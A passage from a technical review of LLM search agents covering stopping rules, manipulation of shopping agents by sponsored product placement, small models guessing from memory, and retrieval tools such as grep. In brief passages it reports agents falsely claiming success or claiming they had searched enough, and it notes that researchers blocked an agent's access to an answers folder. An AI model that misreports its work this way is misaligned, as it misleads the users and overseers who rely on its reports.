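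Tongyi DeepResearch gained the most, which is odd because it was one of the two agents that kept improving as they searched. It probably gained because it often failed to finish, as it did in the tests by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, and the controller made it answer in time. Results from a version of the controller that ignored novelty support this explanation. That version cut Tongyi's searches to 18.1, yet accuracy was still 45.6%, compared with 37.9% without a controller. It made all six other agents less accurate than having no controller, presumably because it stopped them too soon.

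For some agents, the gain in accuracy seems to come more from the new queries than from stopping. With a version that relied mainly on query diversity, WebWeaver made almost the same number of searches as before (74.0), but its accuracy rose to 51.2%. The full controller reached almost the same accuracy with 23 fewer searches.

Part of the gain could come from Claude's help, since some of these agents are small models. But ReAct and WebWeaver already run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they gained about 3.5 points each, so this can't be the whole explanation. (WebWeaver's gain is statistically significant and ReAct's isn't.)

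In one of the best cases, the question was about an actress who had gone to prison over a play she and her husband produced in the early 1970s. Without the controller, Tongyi DeepResearch took 89 steps, found none of the relevant documents and gave no answer. With it, Claude guessed that the play had run into political censorship and tried Turkey, then Greece under the military junta. The search for Greek actresses immediately returned five relevant documents about Tzeni Karezi, and the run ended with the right answer at step 13.

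The controller stopped that run after only one search with no new documents, and the search before it had a novelty of 0.4. Its instructions don't call for stopping then. It also stopped too early on a question whose answer was a short film called *Lipstick*. The agent had found a description of the film by step 13 and was making one last check when the controller stopped it, and the final answer didn't name the film. In the run without the controller, the agent answered correctly after 37 steps.

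The controller can also fail to stop. One question depended partly on which university a film director had attended, and no document in the collection contained this. The controller kept suggesting new directions for about 30 steps, so the agent took 63 steps to reach an answer that it had found in 32 without the controller.

On NeuCLIR, a collection of translated foreign-language documents, AgentCPM-Explore made half as many searches and its recall dropped from 52.1% to 42.5%, a statistically significant loss. This contradicts Soudani and colleagues' conclusion that performance improved or stayed level everywhere.

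### Stopping when searches stop being useful

Novelty is a rough guide because a new document can be useless. The first World Cup search had a novelty of 1.0 and returned nothing relevant. Xiong and colleagues therefore combine novelty with effectiveness, an estimate of how much the evidence helps the agent answer. The utility of the evidence $e_l$ from search $l$ is

$$U(e_l)=\rho\cdot\text{Novelty}(e_l)+(1-\rho)\cdot\text{Effectiveness}(e_l)$$

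where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. If utility stays below a threshold for several searches in a row, the agent gets the message "Stop searching".

Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.5 and the rule stops the agent after two consecutive searches with a utility below the threshold of 0.2. A search with a novelty of 0.2 that doesn't help at all has a utility of 0.1, so two in a row would stop the agent. Requiring two gives the agent a chance to recover from one bad query. But a search that returns only new, useless documents has a utility of 0.5, so the rule wouldn't stop the agent as long as its searches kept returning them.

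A matching rule addresses agents that stop too soon. If recent searches have been useful but the model still isn't confident in the right answer, it gets a message to search once more. This check requires the right answer, which is available in training but not when a user asks a question. Xiong and colleagues therefore use the messages only in training and gradually withdraw them, so that the finished agent has to decide for itself whether to keep searching. Soudani and colleagues' controller needs no training and can be added to an existing agent, but it has to run every time the agent does.

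The trained 3B agent adjusted how much it searched to suit the question. Compared with a version trained without any of these controls, it searched less on Natural Questions (1.6 times instead of 2.0) and more on HotpotQA (2.4 instead of 1.8). Its average exact match over the seven Search-R1 collections was 0.411, compared with 0.380 without the messages to stop or continue. Each search at first showed only the title and first sentence of each passage, and training also guided the agent on which passages to open in full. Without that guidance, the score was 0.364. An agent with the same display but none of the controls scored only 0.311, so showing less text wasn't enough by itself.

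The 3B agent beat the Search-R1 instruct model of the same size by 8.6 points, and a 7B version beat its counterpart by 9.4. These are large gains, but Deng and colleagues scored slightly higher without a stopping rule. They trained the same two starting models with a more stable version of GRPO, rewarding only the final answer. Xiong and colleagues also didn't test their agents on BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent may have to decide whether to stop after its thirtieth search instead of its second.

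## CAVEAT-Shop and small search agents: stopping too early

An agent that searches for too long wastes money but may still give the right answer, while one that finishes too soon can't correct itself. The same agent can make both mistakes. The trained *KARL* agent sometimes kept searching after finding the answer, but on another question it gave up after only 13 queries without answering.

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) studied early stopping in simulated online shops, where the agent finishes by buying something. The agents bought too soon even when they had plenty of steps left.

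### A shop with one right purchase

CAVEAT has nine marketplaces, and CAVEAT-Shop is the general store. A request combines requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, with preferences, such as low weight and long battery life. Each catalogue has exactly one product that meets every requirement and beats all the other qualifying products on every preference. Buying any other product, or buying nothing, counts as a failure.

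Each task has two versions with the same request, products and prices. In one, the shop promotes some products using eight common sales techniques, including sponsored slots, a biased ranking, discount badges and costs that appear late. The promoted products are chosen at random but never include the right one, and none of the techniques involves false information. The other version, the matched control, uses none of these techniques. Any difference in score therefore comes from how the shop presents its products.

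Across the nine marketplaces, five models bought the right product in 78.6% of control runs and 17.3% of runs with promotion. Li and colleagues also tested one technique at a time on GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, at low reasoning effort. Two techniques that control what the agent sees first lowered its success rate in CAVEAT-Shop from 100% to 63.3% (sponsored slots) and 75% (biased ranking). Low-stock warnings and popularity claims lowered it by less than two percentage points.

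### Page 1 of 88

CAVEAT-Hard has five tasks, each with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. At high effort, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the right product in 90% of control runs and in none of the 50 runs with promotion. In all 50, it stopped on page 1 and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best. The right product is never on the first page of the default order, so the agent could not have bought it without looking further. No run in the study reached the 250-step limit.

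The agent could have found the right product without reading all 88 pages. The shop offers filters and sorting, and the right product is best on every preference. If the shop can sort by one of those preferences, an agent can read down the list to the first product that meets all the requirements. The control runs show that GPT-5.6-Sol could find the right product in a catalogue this large when promoted products didn't fill the first page.

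Li and colleagues also reviewed 200 randomly chosen runs from the standard tasks. Agents searched more broadly in successful runs, but they often wrote that they had searched enough in both successful and failed runs. Such a statement is therefore poor evidence that an agent has searched enough. *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, reports that 64 of 71 failed runs ended with a claim of success. A weaker 7B agent in the same study more often kept going until it hit its limit of 100 steps.

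### Moving one product to the top

To test how much early visibility matters, Li and colleagues moved an inferior product in each of the 20 standard CAVEAT-Shop tasks to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. They changed nothing else and ran each task three times. When the product was in its normal position, agents visited it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. When it was in the sponsored slot, they visited it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48.

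Agents visited the product in only 15 more runs when it was in the sponsored slot, so the extra visits can't account for 48 more purchases. In the normal position, agents looked at the product and chose something better. In the sponsored slot, they may have stopped before they reached the better product, or they may have compared both and given too much weight to the prominent one. The purchase counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

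Agents can also stop before finding one fact they need. In another test, the search results showed the price of a product's basic version, but the price of the version the user wanted appeared only on the product page. GPT-5.6-Terra, a smaller model in the same family, made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 runs at low effort, and each time it bought the product whose full price was missing from the search results. Li and colleagues also identified 23 runs in which the agent found the right product but rejected it because it misread, forgot or misjudged a fact, most often the price.

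### What carries over to the basic loop

A shopping agent can click, filter, sort, fill a cart and pay, so it has many more actions than an agent in a think, search and finish loop. Sponsored slots and late fees also have no close equivalent in a Wikipedia search. The decision to stop is similar, though. Shopping and question-answering agents both see results in an order they didn't choose, and both have to decide whether an acceptable candidate is good enough to end the run.

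The failure rate on one task doesn't apply to the other, because it's harder to stop safely when shopping for the best product. An agent can confirm who coached a football team from one good document, but it can't rule out a lighter product elsewhere in the shop by reading a single product page.

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, measured early stopping in question answering. They checked whether 7B agents had retrieved clear and sufficient evidence at any point before answering:

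| Agent | Answered without ever having good evidence | Had good evidence but didn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Prompted with examples | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% |

As a group, the trained agents, which included Search-R1, were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they had no supporting evidence. Shao and colleagues had removed questions that agents could answer correctly without searching, so the gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of questions. Reinforcement learning seems to reduce early answers a good deal, but it can also teach agents to search too much.

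### Small models that guess

Small models know less than large ones, so they have more reason to search. Yet Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Search, Do not Guess* that small models search less. They ran Qwen3 models of five sizes in a loop with only search and answer commands. The scores are F1, and the search counts are for HotpotQA.

| Model | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | BrowseComp-Plus | Searches per question |
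|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 19.4 | 34.4 | 4.6 | – |
| 1.7B | 42.3 | 50.6 | 3.2 | 1.72 |
| 4B | 53.4 | 69.1 | 7.0 | – |
| 8B | 58.2 | 71.5 | 16.0 | 2.84 |
| 32B | 60.3 | 73.1 | 21.0 | 3.02 |
| 1.7B, copying the 32B model | 47.9 | 53.2 | 10.1 | 1.89 |
| 0.6B, trained to always search | 47.0 | 62.9 | 9.0 | – |
| 1.7B, trained to always search | 57.6 | 70.6 | 10.0 | 2.47 |

One question is which country the director of the film *The Great Silence* was born in. The 32B model looks up the director, Sergio Corbucci, then his birthplace, and answers Italy. The untrained 1.7B model writes that it needs to search but never does. It wrongly names Sergio Leone from memory, expresses doubt, switches to Corbucci and concludes that the name sounds Spanish.

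Liu and colleagues don't report how many answers came purely from memory, but they examined 66 questions that the 32B model got right and the 1.7B model that copied it got wrong. They attributed 33 of the failures to hallucination, which includes trusting a false memory or distrusting a correct search result, and 23 to insufficient or poor retrieval. Both problems occurred in 16 cases, so 40 failures involved at least one of them, while only 13 involved a reasoning error.

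Not every missing search was a decision to guess. Small models also struggled to write search commands in the required format.

### Why copying a larger model didn't help

The usual way to improve a small agent is to train it on a larger one's successful trajectories, as Yao and colleagues did with PaLM. Liu and colleagues had the 32B model answer 18,000 HotpotQA questions and trained the 1.7B model on the trajectories with good answers. The smaller model's HotpotQA score rose by 5.6 points, which closed less than a third of the gap to the larger model. It still searched only 1.89 times per question.

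The 32B model sometimes skips a search because it can already recall the fact. The small model's training data includes these correct answers from memory, so it learns to skip the search too. But it can't recall the fact, so it guesses.

To check that retrieval was the main problem, Liu and colleagues gave a 1.7B model the evidence that the 32B model had found for 926 questions. They reported that this raised its accuracy from 47.9% to 74.7%. The comparison may overstate the gain, because the 32B model had answered all 926 questions correctly, while the 47.9% looks like the copying model's score on the ordinary HotpotQA sample. Even with the right evidence, the small model failed on about a quarter of the questions, so reading and reasoning were problems too.

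### Training a model to search every time

To remedy this, Liu and colleagues changed which trajectories the small model copies. They told the 32B model to act as if it knew nothing about the world and to look up every fact. They then discarded trajectories that contained phrases like "I remember" or didn't search consistently. The 1.7B model trained on the rest made 2.47 searches per question and came within about three points of the 32B model on both HotpotQA and Bamboogle.

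On HotpotQA, the gain over ordinary copying is 9.7 points. The paper's abstract gives this gain as 15.3 points, but that is the gain over the untrained model. On BrowseComp-Plus, the always-search model did no better than the copying model (10.0 against 10.1), so the method mainly helps when a question needs a few straightforward searches. The small agents also had help from a 32B model, which summarised the search results for them.

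The trained agents also handled failed searches better. When the researchers made 10% of searches return nothing useful, the always-search agents lost about two points, while the untrained and copying models lost about 12.

A small model can lose accuracy by skipping searches, even when it is very sure of the answer. Liu and colleagues used a separate classifier to estimate the model's confidence from its internal activity. When the always-search 1.7B agent answered its most confident 5% of queries from memory, its HotpotQA score fell by 4.8 points, while the 32B model's fell by only 0.3. At 2.47 searches per question, 5% of queries can affect at most about 12 questions in 100, so the score on the affected questions fell a lot. A reward like SAAS's, which penalizes searching, would probably be a bad choice for a model this small.

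### Checks from outside the agent

Telling an agent to search more is easier than retraining it, but it doesn't work very well. Li and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for the CAVEAT agents, including not to buy the first acceptable option and to inspect every option where possible. They compared this with two additions to the program around the agent. One was a specification that the model wrote from the user's request before browsing and couldn't change later. The other was a verification tool that the agent could call before buying. These are the results for GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort on CAVEAT-Hard, with promotion switched on:

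| Setup | Right purchases |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.0% |
| Instructions only | 13.3% |
| Fixed specification only | 6.7% |
| Verification tool only | 66.7% |
| Specification and tool | 80.0% |

With three runs of each task, 13.3% is two successes out of 15 and 80% is 12 out of 15. The difference is large enough to be convincing despite so few runs. The instructions also nearly doubled the number of steps, so the difference isn't just a matter of effort.

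To get the tool's approval, the agent must list every remaining candidate and quote the page text that shows how many results or pages there are. This makes it hard to stop on page 1 of 88. Some agents searched more widely before they had called the tool. How well the approach works still depends on the model. On the standard tasks, the open model Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4.2% with both additions, and 22.9% after it was trained to use them.

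Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, went further and took the final decision away from the agent. Their agent, running on GPT-5.5, had to improve a model that predicts how much land burns in different parts of the world. The agent tended to settle on the first defensible idea and write its report after one shallow pass. When they added a paragraph to the prompt asking it to borrow ideas from other fields, it combined ideas earlier but still stopped after one pass.

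They then had a separate program watch the run. When the agent finished, the program sent a summary of the evidence to another instance of GPT-5.5, which judged whether the work was complete. If it wasn't, the program could reopen the run. In one run, the program made the agent try combinations it had skipped. In another, it kept the agent from stopping at a candidate whose score was within noise of the starting model's.

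This evidence comes from only a few runs, and the comparison with the prompt isn't quite fair, because the added paragraph asked for different ideas, not a longer search. But an outside program can act after the agent has stopped, which no prompt can do.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) reports larger numbers on a related question. When the agent's own completion marker determined when a run ended, 114 of 336 runs ended correctly, compared with 164 when the program running the agent determined it. Only eight of the failures with the marker were premature stops, though. Another 62 happened because the agent replied without a marker and the program ended the session, so most of the gain came from no longer relying on the marker.

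An outside check can also assess the evidence itself. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) describes a research system for companies. Before each step, the system defines what evidence will be sufficient. In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) tested a similar idea on multi-hop questions. A small model lists the facts that the answer will need, and after each search a checker compares the retrieved sentences with the list. The search is complete when every fact has support.

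By this standard, a 7B agent stopped too soon on 51% of HotpotQA questions, 64% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 79% of MuSiQue questions. Roh and Han made it continue on the HotpotQA questions where it had stopped too soon, until it passed the check or had used eight rounds of search. Exact match on these questions rose from 16.2% to 32.3%.

The agent was searching a small set of paragraphs that always included the evidence. When Roh and Han tried the checker on a 3B agent that searched all of Wikipedia, it confirmed every fact for only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions. If an agent in that setting could stop only after the checker had confirmed every fact, it would nearly always use its whole budget.

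### When more search doesn't help

In the run where Srinivasan and Paragiri's program forced another pass, the agent kept the original fire model. That may have been the right decision, but the extra search didn't produce anything better. Roh and Han's 7B agent also gained nothing from using all eight rounds on every question where it had stopped too soon. It scored 31.1%, compared with 32.3% when it stopped at the checker's signal. The difference is about six questions out of 511, so the extra rounds probably neither helped nor hurt.

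More search results can make an agent's choice worse. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, agents ordered from restaurants on behalf of customers. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 lowered the value customers got by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but models that explored more didn't do better.

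### Why agents stop too soon

Overconfidence in memory explains the small Qwen3 models' behavior well, since they answered without looking things up and improved when training removed that option. It can't explain the CAVEAT failures, because the researchers invented the names of all the products, brands and sellers, so GPT-5.6-Sol had nothing to remember about them.

Anchoring on the first acceptable result fits the shopping agents better, and would explain why an inferior product sold so well from a sponsored slot. In *Magentic Marketplace*, agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. (The businesses in a related test were identical, and if these were too, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer.) The habit is also hard to remove with a prompt. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a product's position still affected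 what shopping agents chose after they were told to ignore it. But anchoring can't explain why a small model guesses before it has seen any results.

Agents may also stop because they can't tell how much they haven't searched. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SeekerGym* by showing six models some of the passages from a long article and asking what share of the passages had been found. Four of the six would have done better by giving the average share every time, and all six guessed too high when almost nothing had been found.

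GPT-oss-120b, the best of the six, gave estimates that were within 38 percentage points of the true share 90% of the time. With that margin, even if it estimated that it had found everything, the true share could be as low as 62%. The six are mostly small or older models, so the strongest current models may make better estimates.

This third explanation covers both the small models and the shopping agents. It fits the finding that agents claimed to have searched enough whether or not they had, and the success of the CAVEAT verification tool, which makes the agent show how much of the catalogue it has covered. But it isn't sufficient alone, because GPT-5.6-Sol presumably had the same difficulty in the control runs and still succeeded 90% of the time. Most likely, agents are poor at judging how much is left to search, so a confident memory or an attractive first page is enough to make them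 stop.

A shop can display that it has 2,112 products, but a web search agent usually has no such total. Its program would need another way to check coverage, such as a list of the facts the answer requires.

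## Retrieval tools compared: one search command, several, or a shell

Most of the search agents described so far had a single search command, and some could also open a document. The usual argument for so few commands is that the agent picks the wrong tool less often, has a shorter prompt, and is easier to train. But a single search command may be imprecise and need more steps, and an agent that depends on one search engine can't work around that engine's mistakes. The 2022 Wikipedia agent had this last problem, though its interface was deliberately weak. Several studies from 2026 compared agents with different sets of tools, and their results bear on most of these arguments.

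### Keyword search, semantic search and reading

Du, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A-RAG*, split retrieval into three commands, which work on documents cut into chunks of about 1,000 tokens. Keyword search looks for exact words. It scores each chunk by

$$\sum_k \mathrm{count}(k)\times |k|$$

where $\mathrm{count}(k)$ is the number of times keyword $k$ appears in the chunk and $|k|$ is its length in characters. One mention of a nine-letter name therefore counts as much as three mentions of a three-letter word, because longer words tend to be more specific.

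Semantic search matches by meaning, like Search-R1's search engine, but compares the query with single sentences instead of whole passages. Both searches return only the matching sentences and their chunk numbers. The agent then chooses which chunks to open with the remaining command, chunk read. If it asks for a chunk it has already read, it gets a short notice instead of the text. The loop is otherwise much like ReAct's, with one tool call at a time.

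Du and colleagues removed one command at a time, and also ran an agent with semantic search alone. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model accepted when the agent was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The last two columns are the medical and fiction parts of the GraphRAG-Bench benchmark.

| Tools | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Medical | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
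| Semantic search alone | 66.2 | 90.8 | 70.6 | 92.7 | 80.4 |
| All three | 74.1 | 94.5 | 89.7 | 93.1 | 85.3 |
| No keyword search | 72.6 | 93.0 | 88.9 | 93.2 | 85.0 |
| No semantic search | 69.4 | 93.9 | 89.1 | 92.1 | 85.2 |
| No separate reading | 73.6 | 93.6 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 85.1 |

(Without separate reading, the two searches return whole chunks.)

Agents with three tools score about 7 points higher on average than agents with one, but removing any one of the three lowers the average by at most 1.4 points. The largest drop on a single benchmark is 4.7 points, on MuSiQue without semantic search. Two of the removals slightly improve the medical score. On a stricter measure, which checks whether the reference answer appears word for word in the response, removing the separate reading step raises the MuSiQue score from 65.3 to 67.0.

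The tools seem to substitute for each other. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, semantic search alone scores 70.6, and adding either keyword search or separate reading raises the score to about 89. Adding both gains less than one further point. Du and colleagues conclude that tools at several levels of detail are essential, but their ablation mostly supports having two commands instead of one.

The extra commands also made the context much shorter. On MuSiQue, the agent with one tool retrieved 56,360 tokens of text, while the agent with three retrieved 5,663. The notice about repeated chunks may account for some of this reduction. The two extra tool descriptions take up only a few hundred tokens, so the argument that fewer tools mean shorter prompts fails for sets this small.

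More search tools wouldn't fix most of the remaining errors. Du and colleagues read 100 of the three-tool agent's wrong answers on MuSiQue. In about a third of them, the agent had opened a chunk with the right answer but got distracted by something else in its context.

### Training a small model to use three tools

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, trained a 3B Qwen model on almost the same set of commands. Keyword search and semantic search each return five sentences, a read command opens the paragraph that a sentence came from, and an answer command ends the run. The reward is

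$$R = R_A + 0.7\,R_R + 0.15\,R_S + 0.15\,R_E$$

$R_A$ is the F1 score of the answer. $R_R$ measures how well the paragraphs that the agent opened match the ones known to contain the evidence. $R_S$ is 1 if both kinds of search found at least one of those paragraphs, and 0 otherwise. $R_E$ is the share of the turn limit left unused. The agent gets it only if its answer scores above 0.5, so a quick but poor guess doesn't earn it.

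The trained agent often starts with a semantic search, opens a promising paragraph, and then uses a name from that paragraph in a keyword search. One question is about an Eminem song with vocals by the singer who made the album *Unapologetic*. The agent's semantic search returned a misleading result about another album, *Encore*. The agent then ran a keyword search for "Eminem vocals Unapologetic", which found Rihanna and the song "The Monster", and opened the paragraph on *Unapologetic* to check that the album was Rihanna's.

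For the ablation, Gandhi and colleagues trained each version separately on 5,500 HotpotQA questions.

| Version | Exact match | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All three tools | 0.510 | – |
| No keyword search | 0.498 | 0.012 |
| No semantic search | 0.438 | 0.072 |
| No separate reading | 0.388 | 0.122 |

Removing the read command lowered the score ten times as much as removing keyword search. Without keyword search, the agent answered about six fewer of the 500 test questions correctly, which could easily be chance.

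In *A-RAG*, by contrast, reading mattered least. Model size may explain some of the difference. When searches returned whole paragraphs, the 3B agent tended to repeat the original question with a new name added, apparently because it couldn't tell which detail to follow up. GPT-5-mini handles long passages better. But the ablation also changed the reward. An agent that can't open paragraphs can't earn $R_R$, so this version lost its strongest signal about where the evidence was. The 0.122 therefore probably overstates how much the command itself helps. The versions with only one search also lost $R_S$, though $R_S$ has much less weight.

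*GRASP* gives some support to the claim that small action sets are easier to train. Before training, the 3B model scored 0.17 on HotpotQA with all three tools, and 0.30 when the program ran one semantic search for it and had it answer from the results. Training raised the three-tool agent's score to 0.53, compared with 0.45 for a Search-R1 agent with a single search command. On MuSiQue the scores were much closer, at 0.23 for the three-tool agent and 0.22 for Search-R1. *GRASP* also needed training questions with labelled evidence, which Search-R1 didn't, and Gandhi and colleagues didn't train a three-tool agent on answers alone.

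A single search command can use more than one search engine. Gandhi and colleagues also tested a hybrid search, which collects 50 candidates from keyword search and 50 from semantic search, then uses another model to pick the best five. In a single search on HotpotQA, it found 86% of the evidence paragraphs, compared with 73% for semantic search and 61% for keyword search. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it did no better than semantic search.

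How much a tool adds also depends on what else the agent can do. In *AgentHop* (2026), agents answered questions about scientific papers with seven tools, some of which let them follow references from one paper to the next. Removing keyword search lowered accuracy by only 3 to 10 points, depending on the model, while removing the remaining tools lowered it by another 23 to 35. Web pages also have links, but an agent with only a plain search command cannot follow them.

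### One query done both ways

In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the search engine with ordinary shell commands, the text commands that programmers type to control a computer. Their agents use these commands to search the raw text files, a method the researchers call direct corpus interaction. The most important command is `grep`, which prints every line of a file that contains a given string.

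Suppose an agent has to find out who wrote an early script for a Spider-Man film. With a search engine, it might send the first line below as a query. In Li and colleagues' illustration, an agent with a shell runs the other two lines.

```
search("early screenplay for a Spider-Man film")

grep -n "Spider-Man" wiki_dump.jsonl | grep -i "title" | head -30
grep -n "Spider-Man in film" wiki_dump.jsonl | head -10
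```

The search engine scores every passage against the query and returns only the few that score best. The agent has no way to check why a passage scored badly.

The shell agent combines small steps. The vertical bar passes the output of one command to the next. The first `grep` line finds every entry that mentions Spider-Man, keeps those that also contain "title", and prints at most 30. The next command prints one of the results, an article called "Spider-Man in film", which describes a script with James Cameron's name on it.

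`grep` can't find a passage that expresses the same idea in different words, so the agent has to guess the wording. This is easier when the model can already answer the question without searching. When Li and colleagues asked an agent for the name of Don Quixote's horse, it first searched for "Rocinante". The name evidently came from the model's training, and the agent was using `grep` to confirm it. A later search for "Don Quixote" followed by "horse" failed because the file was too large.

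The shell also lets the agent do things other than search, such as list the files in a folder. One BrowseComp-Plus question gave a dozen clues about a football match that ended 1–0. The agent listed a folder of ESPN pages, and one file name contained the score and date of England against Belgium at the 1990 World Cup, which was the correct match.

Li and colleagues' simpler agent has two tools, a shell and a file reader. That is one fewer than *A-RAG* has, but the shell can list, filter, count and compare files, and run short programs. The number of tools is a poor measure of an agent's freedom because, as in the basic loop, most of that freedom is in what the agent writes as the argument. When Li and colleagues ran a second agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, they had to block the folder that held the answers, which an agent with only a ranked search couldn't have opened.

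The agent used little of this freedom. In 100 runs it issued 3,168 shell commands. About 56% were searches with a limit on the output, 21% were chained searches like the one above, and 2.4% were Python programs.

### What the shell gained

On all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% with a semantic search engine and 80.0% with a shell. The total cost fell from \$1,440 to \$1,016.

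The shell may not account for all 11 points, because the shell agent also ran in Claude Code and the other agent didn't. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) compared `grep` with semantic search on 116 questions about long conversations. `grep` was generally more accurate, but the scores also depended strongly on the program that ran the agent and on whether search results went straight into the context or into a file.

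Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model, on 100 of the questions:

| Tools | Accuracy (%) | Tool calls per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search engine (BM25) | 32 | 19 | \$0.053 |
| Semantic search engine | 45 | 18 | \$0.050 |
| `grep` and a file reader | 61 | 19 | \$0.036 |
| Full shell and a file reader | 73 | 35 | \$0.102 |

The last two rows make the fairest comparison, since both agents ran in the same program. The agent with the full shell scored 12 points higher, but it used nearly twice as many calls and cost almost three times as much. This goes against the idea that a less restricted agent needs fewer steps. The gain may justify the extra steps, but its size is uncertain with 100 questions.

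The 16-point gap between semantic search and `grep` is harder to interpret because the `grep` agent could also read files, while agents with a search engine mostly saw short extracts. *GRASP* suggests that reading matters a lot to a small model. Li and colleagues didn't report an agent with both a semantic search engine and a file reader. The agents' programs also differed, though this probably doesn't matter much. The shell agent's program could shorten old results to save space, and the agent still scored 72% with this turned off.

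The shell agent scored higher despite finding fewer of each question's gold documents, on average 28% compared with 57% for the semantic search agent. Similarly, in the larger Sonnet 4.6 comparison, the other agent had retrieved at least one gold document for 142 of the 176 questions that only the shell agent got right, and all of the gold documents for 59. Li and colleagues conclude that the shell helps an agent make better use of the documents it finds, for example by searching inside them for a date or a name.

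That is plausible, but the small shell agent answered 73 questions correctly, while its record contains a gold document for only 70. At least three right answers must have come from the model's memory, from other documents, or from gold documents that the measure missed.

### Where the search engine wins

Shell search gets worse quickly as the collection grows. When Li and colleagues expanded BrowseComp-Plus from 100,000 to 200,000 documents by adding unrelated web pages, the Sonnet 4.6 agent's accuracy fell by 13.6 points and its tool calls rose from 38.5 to 86.9 per question. At 400,000 documents, its accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 of the 100 runs hit the limit on tool calls.

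They also tested shell agents on 21 million short Wikipedia passages, where the Sonnet 4.6 agent averaged 83.0% on six collections of questions. This seems to conflict with the scaling result because these questions are much easier. They usually name a person or a work that the agent can search for directly, and Sonnet 4.6 probably remembers many of the answers. The best agent with a search engine scored 52.3%, but it ran on a model with only 14 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about the tools.

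An agent can use a search engine to narrow down the collection and a shell to examine what is left. *Dr-DCI* (2026) gives the agent a `pull` command, which fetches documents from the full collection into a folder that the agent can search with the shell. With `pull`, accuracy declined only gradually as the collection grew from 100,000 to 10 million documents, a size at which searching every file became impractical. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) keeps the shell search but uses relevance scores to decide which files the agent searches first.

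Wording matters as well as size. In *Keyword search is all you need*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a shell with tools for searching PDF files. They compared it with the same model answering from five passages returned by a single semantic search. Across five small sets of documents, the keyword agent reached about 91% of the other system's score for correctness. It matched the other system on technical papers about the Solana blockchain, where questions and documents are likely to use the same terms, but reached only 80% of its score on Paul Graham's essays, whose wording is more varied.

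The paper's title is therefore too strong for these five sets, where one semantic search did at least as well as a loop of keyword searches. On company financial reports, however, the keyword agent averaged 32.7% over three runs in the paper's table (the text gives 30.4%), compared with 24.2% for semantic search. Financial reports are long and full of exact terms and tables, which a search engine can cut in half when it splits text into fixed-length passages. Claude 3 Sonnet is an old model, and a stronger one would probably be better at thinking of alternative keywords.

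### How many tools to show

Agents outside question answering may have hundreds of tools. A program then usually ranks the tools against the user's request and shows the model a short list. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, studied how long this list should be. Their system goes down the ranking one tool at a time and learns when to stop. If one of $N$ tools is right and the list contains $K$, a random list would include the right one with probability $K/N$. The reward for a list that includes it is

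$$\log_2\frac{N}{K}$$

With 370 tools, a list that includes the right tool scores 7.5 if it has two tools, 6.2 if it has five, and 2.9 if it has 50. A list without the right tool scores zero. This scoring encourages the system to keep lists short but not to stop too soon.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to choose one tool from each list, for 120 requests:

| List | Right tool on the list (%) | Chosen when on the list (%) | Chosen overall (%) |
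|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9 | 93.1 | 71.7 |
| Always five tools | 84.2 | 87.1 | 73.3 |
| Always one tool | 65.0 | 100.0 | 65.0 |

Over all requests, always showing five tools was slightly better than the adaptive lists, by about two requests out of 120. Repantis and colleagues emphasize the middle column, where the adaptive lists lead by 93.1% to 87.1%. That column includes only requests where the right tool was on the list, and the adaptive lists left it out more often. The lead still suggests that a model makes more mistakes when it has more tools to choose from.

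The same thing happened with requests where the right tool ranked second to fifth. When the adaptive list included the right tool, Claude chose it 76.8% of the time, compared with 60.9% for fixed lists of five. But the adaptive lists included the right tool for only 62.3% of these requests, so Claude's overall success rate with them was about 48%, lower than with the fixed lists.

On ToolBench, which has 3,251 tools, Repantis and colleagues measured only whether the right tool was on the list. A fixed list of five tools included it 64.7% of the time, and adaptive lists averaging 4.4 tools included it 61.9% of the time. The adaptive lists found 16.7% of the right tools that ranked sixth to twentieth, which a list of five can never include. A fixed list of 20 included the right tool 77.3% of the time. A shorter list makes the choice easier but can leave out the right tool, and Repantis and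 colleagues found no clear overall gain from going below five.

### When the library gets large

Large sets of tools lengthen the prompt more noticeably. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens before the agent had read a user's request. That is roughly as much text as *A-RAG*'s one-tool agent retrieved for a whole MuSiQue question. Prompt length is therefore a good argument against dozens of tools, though not against three.

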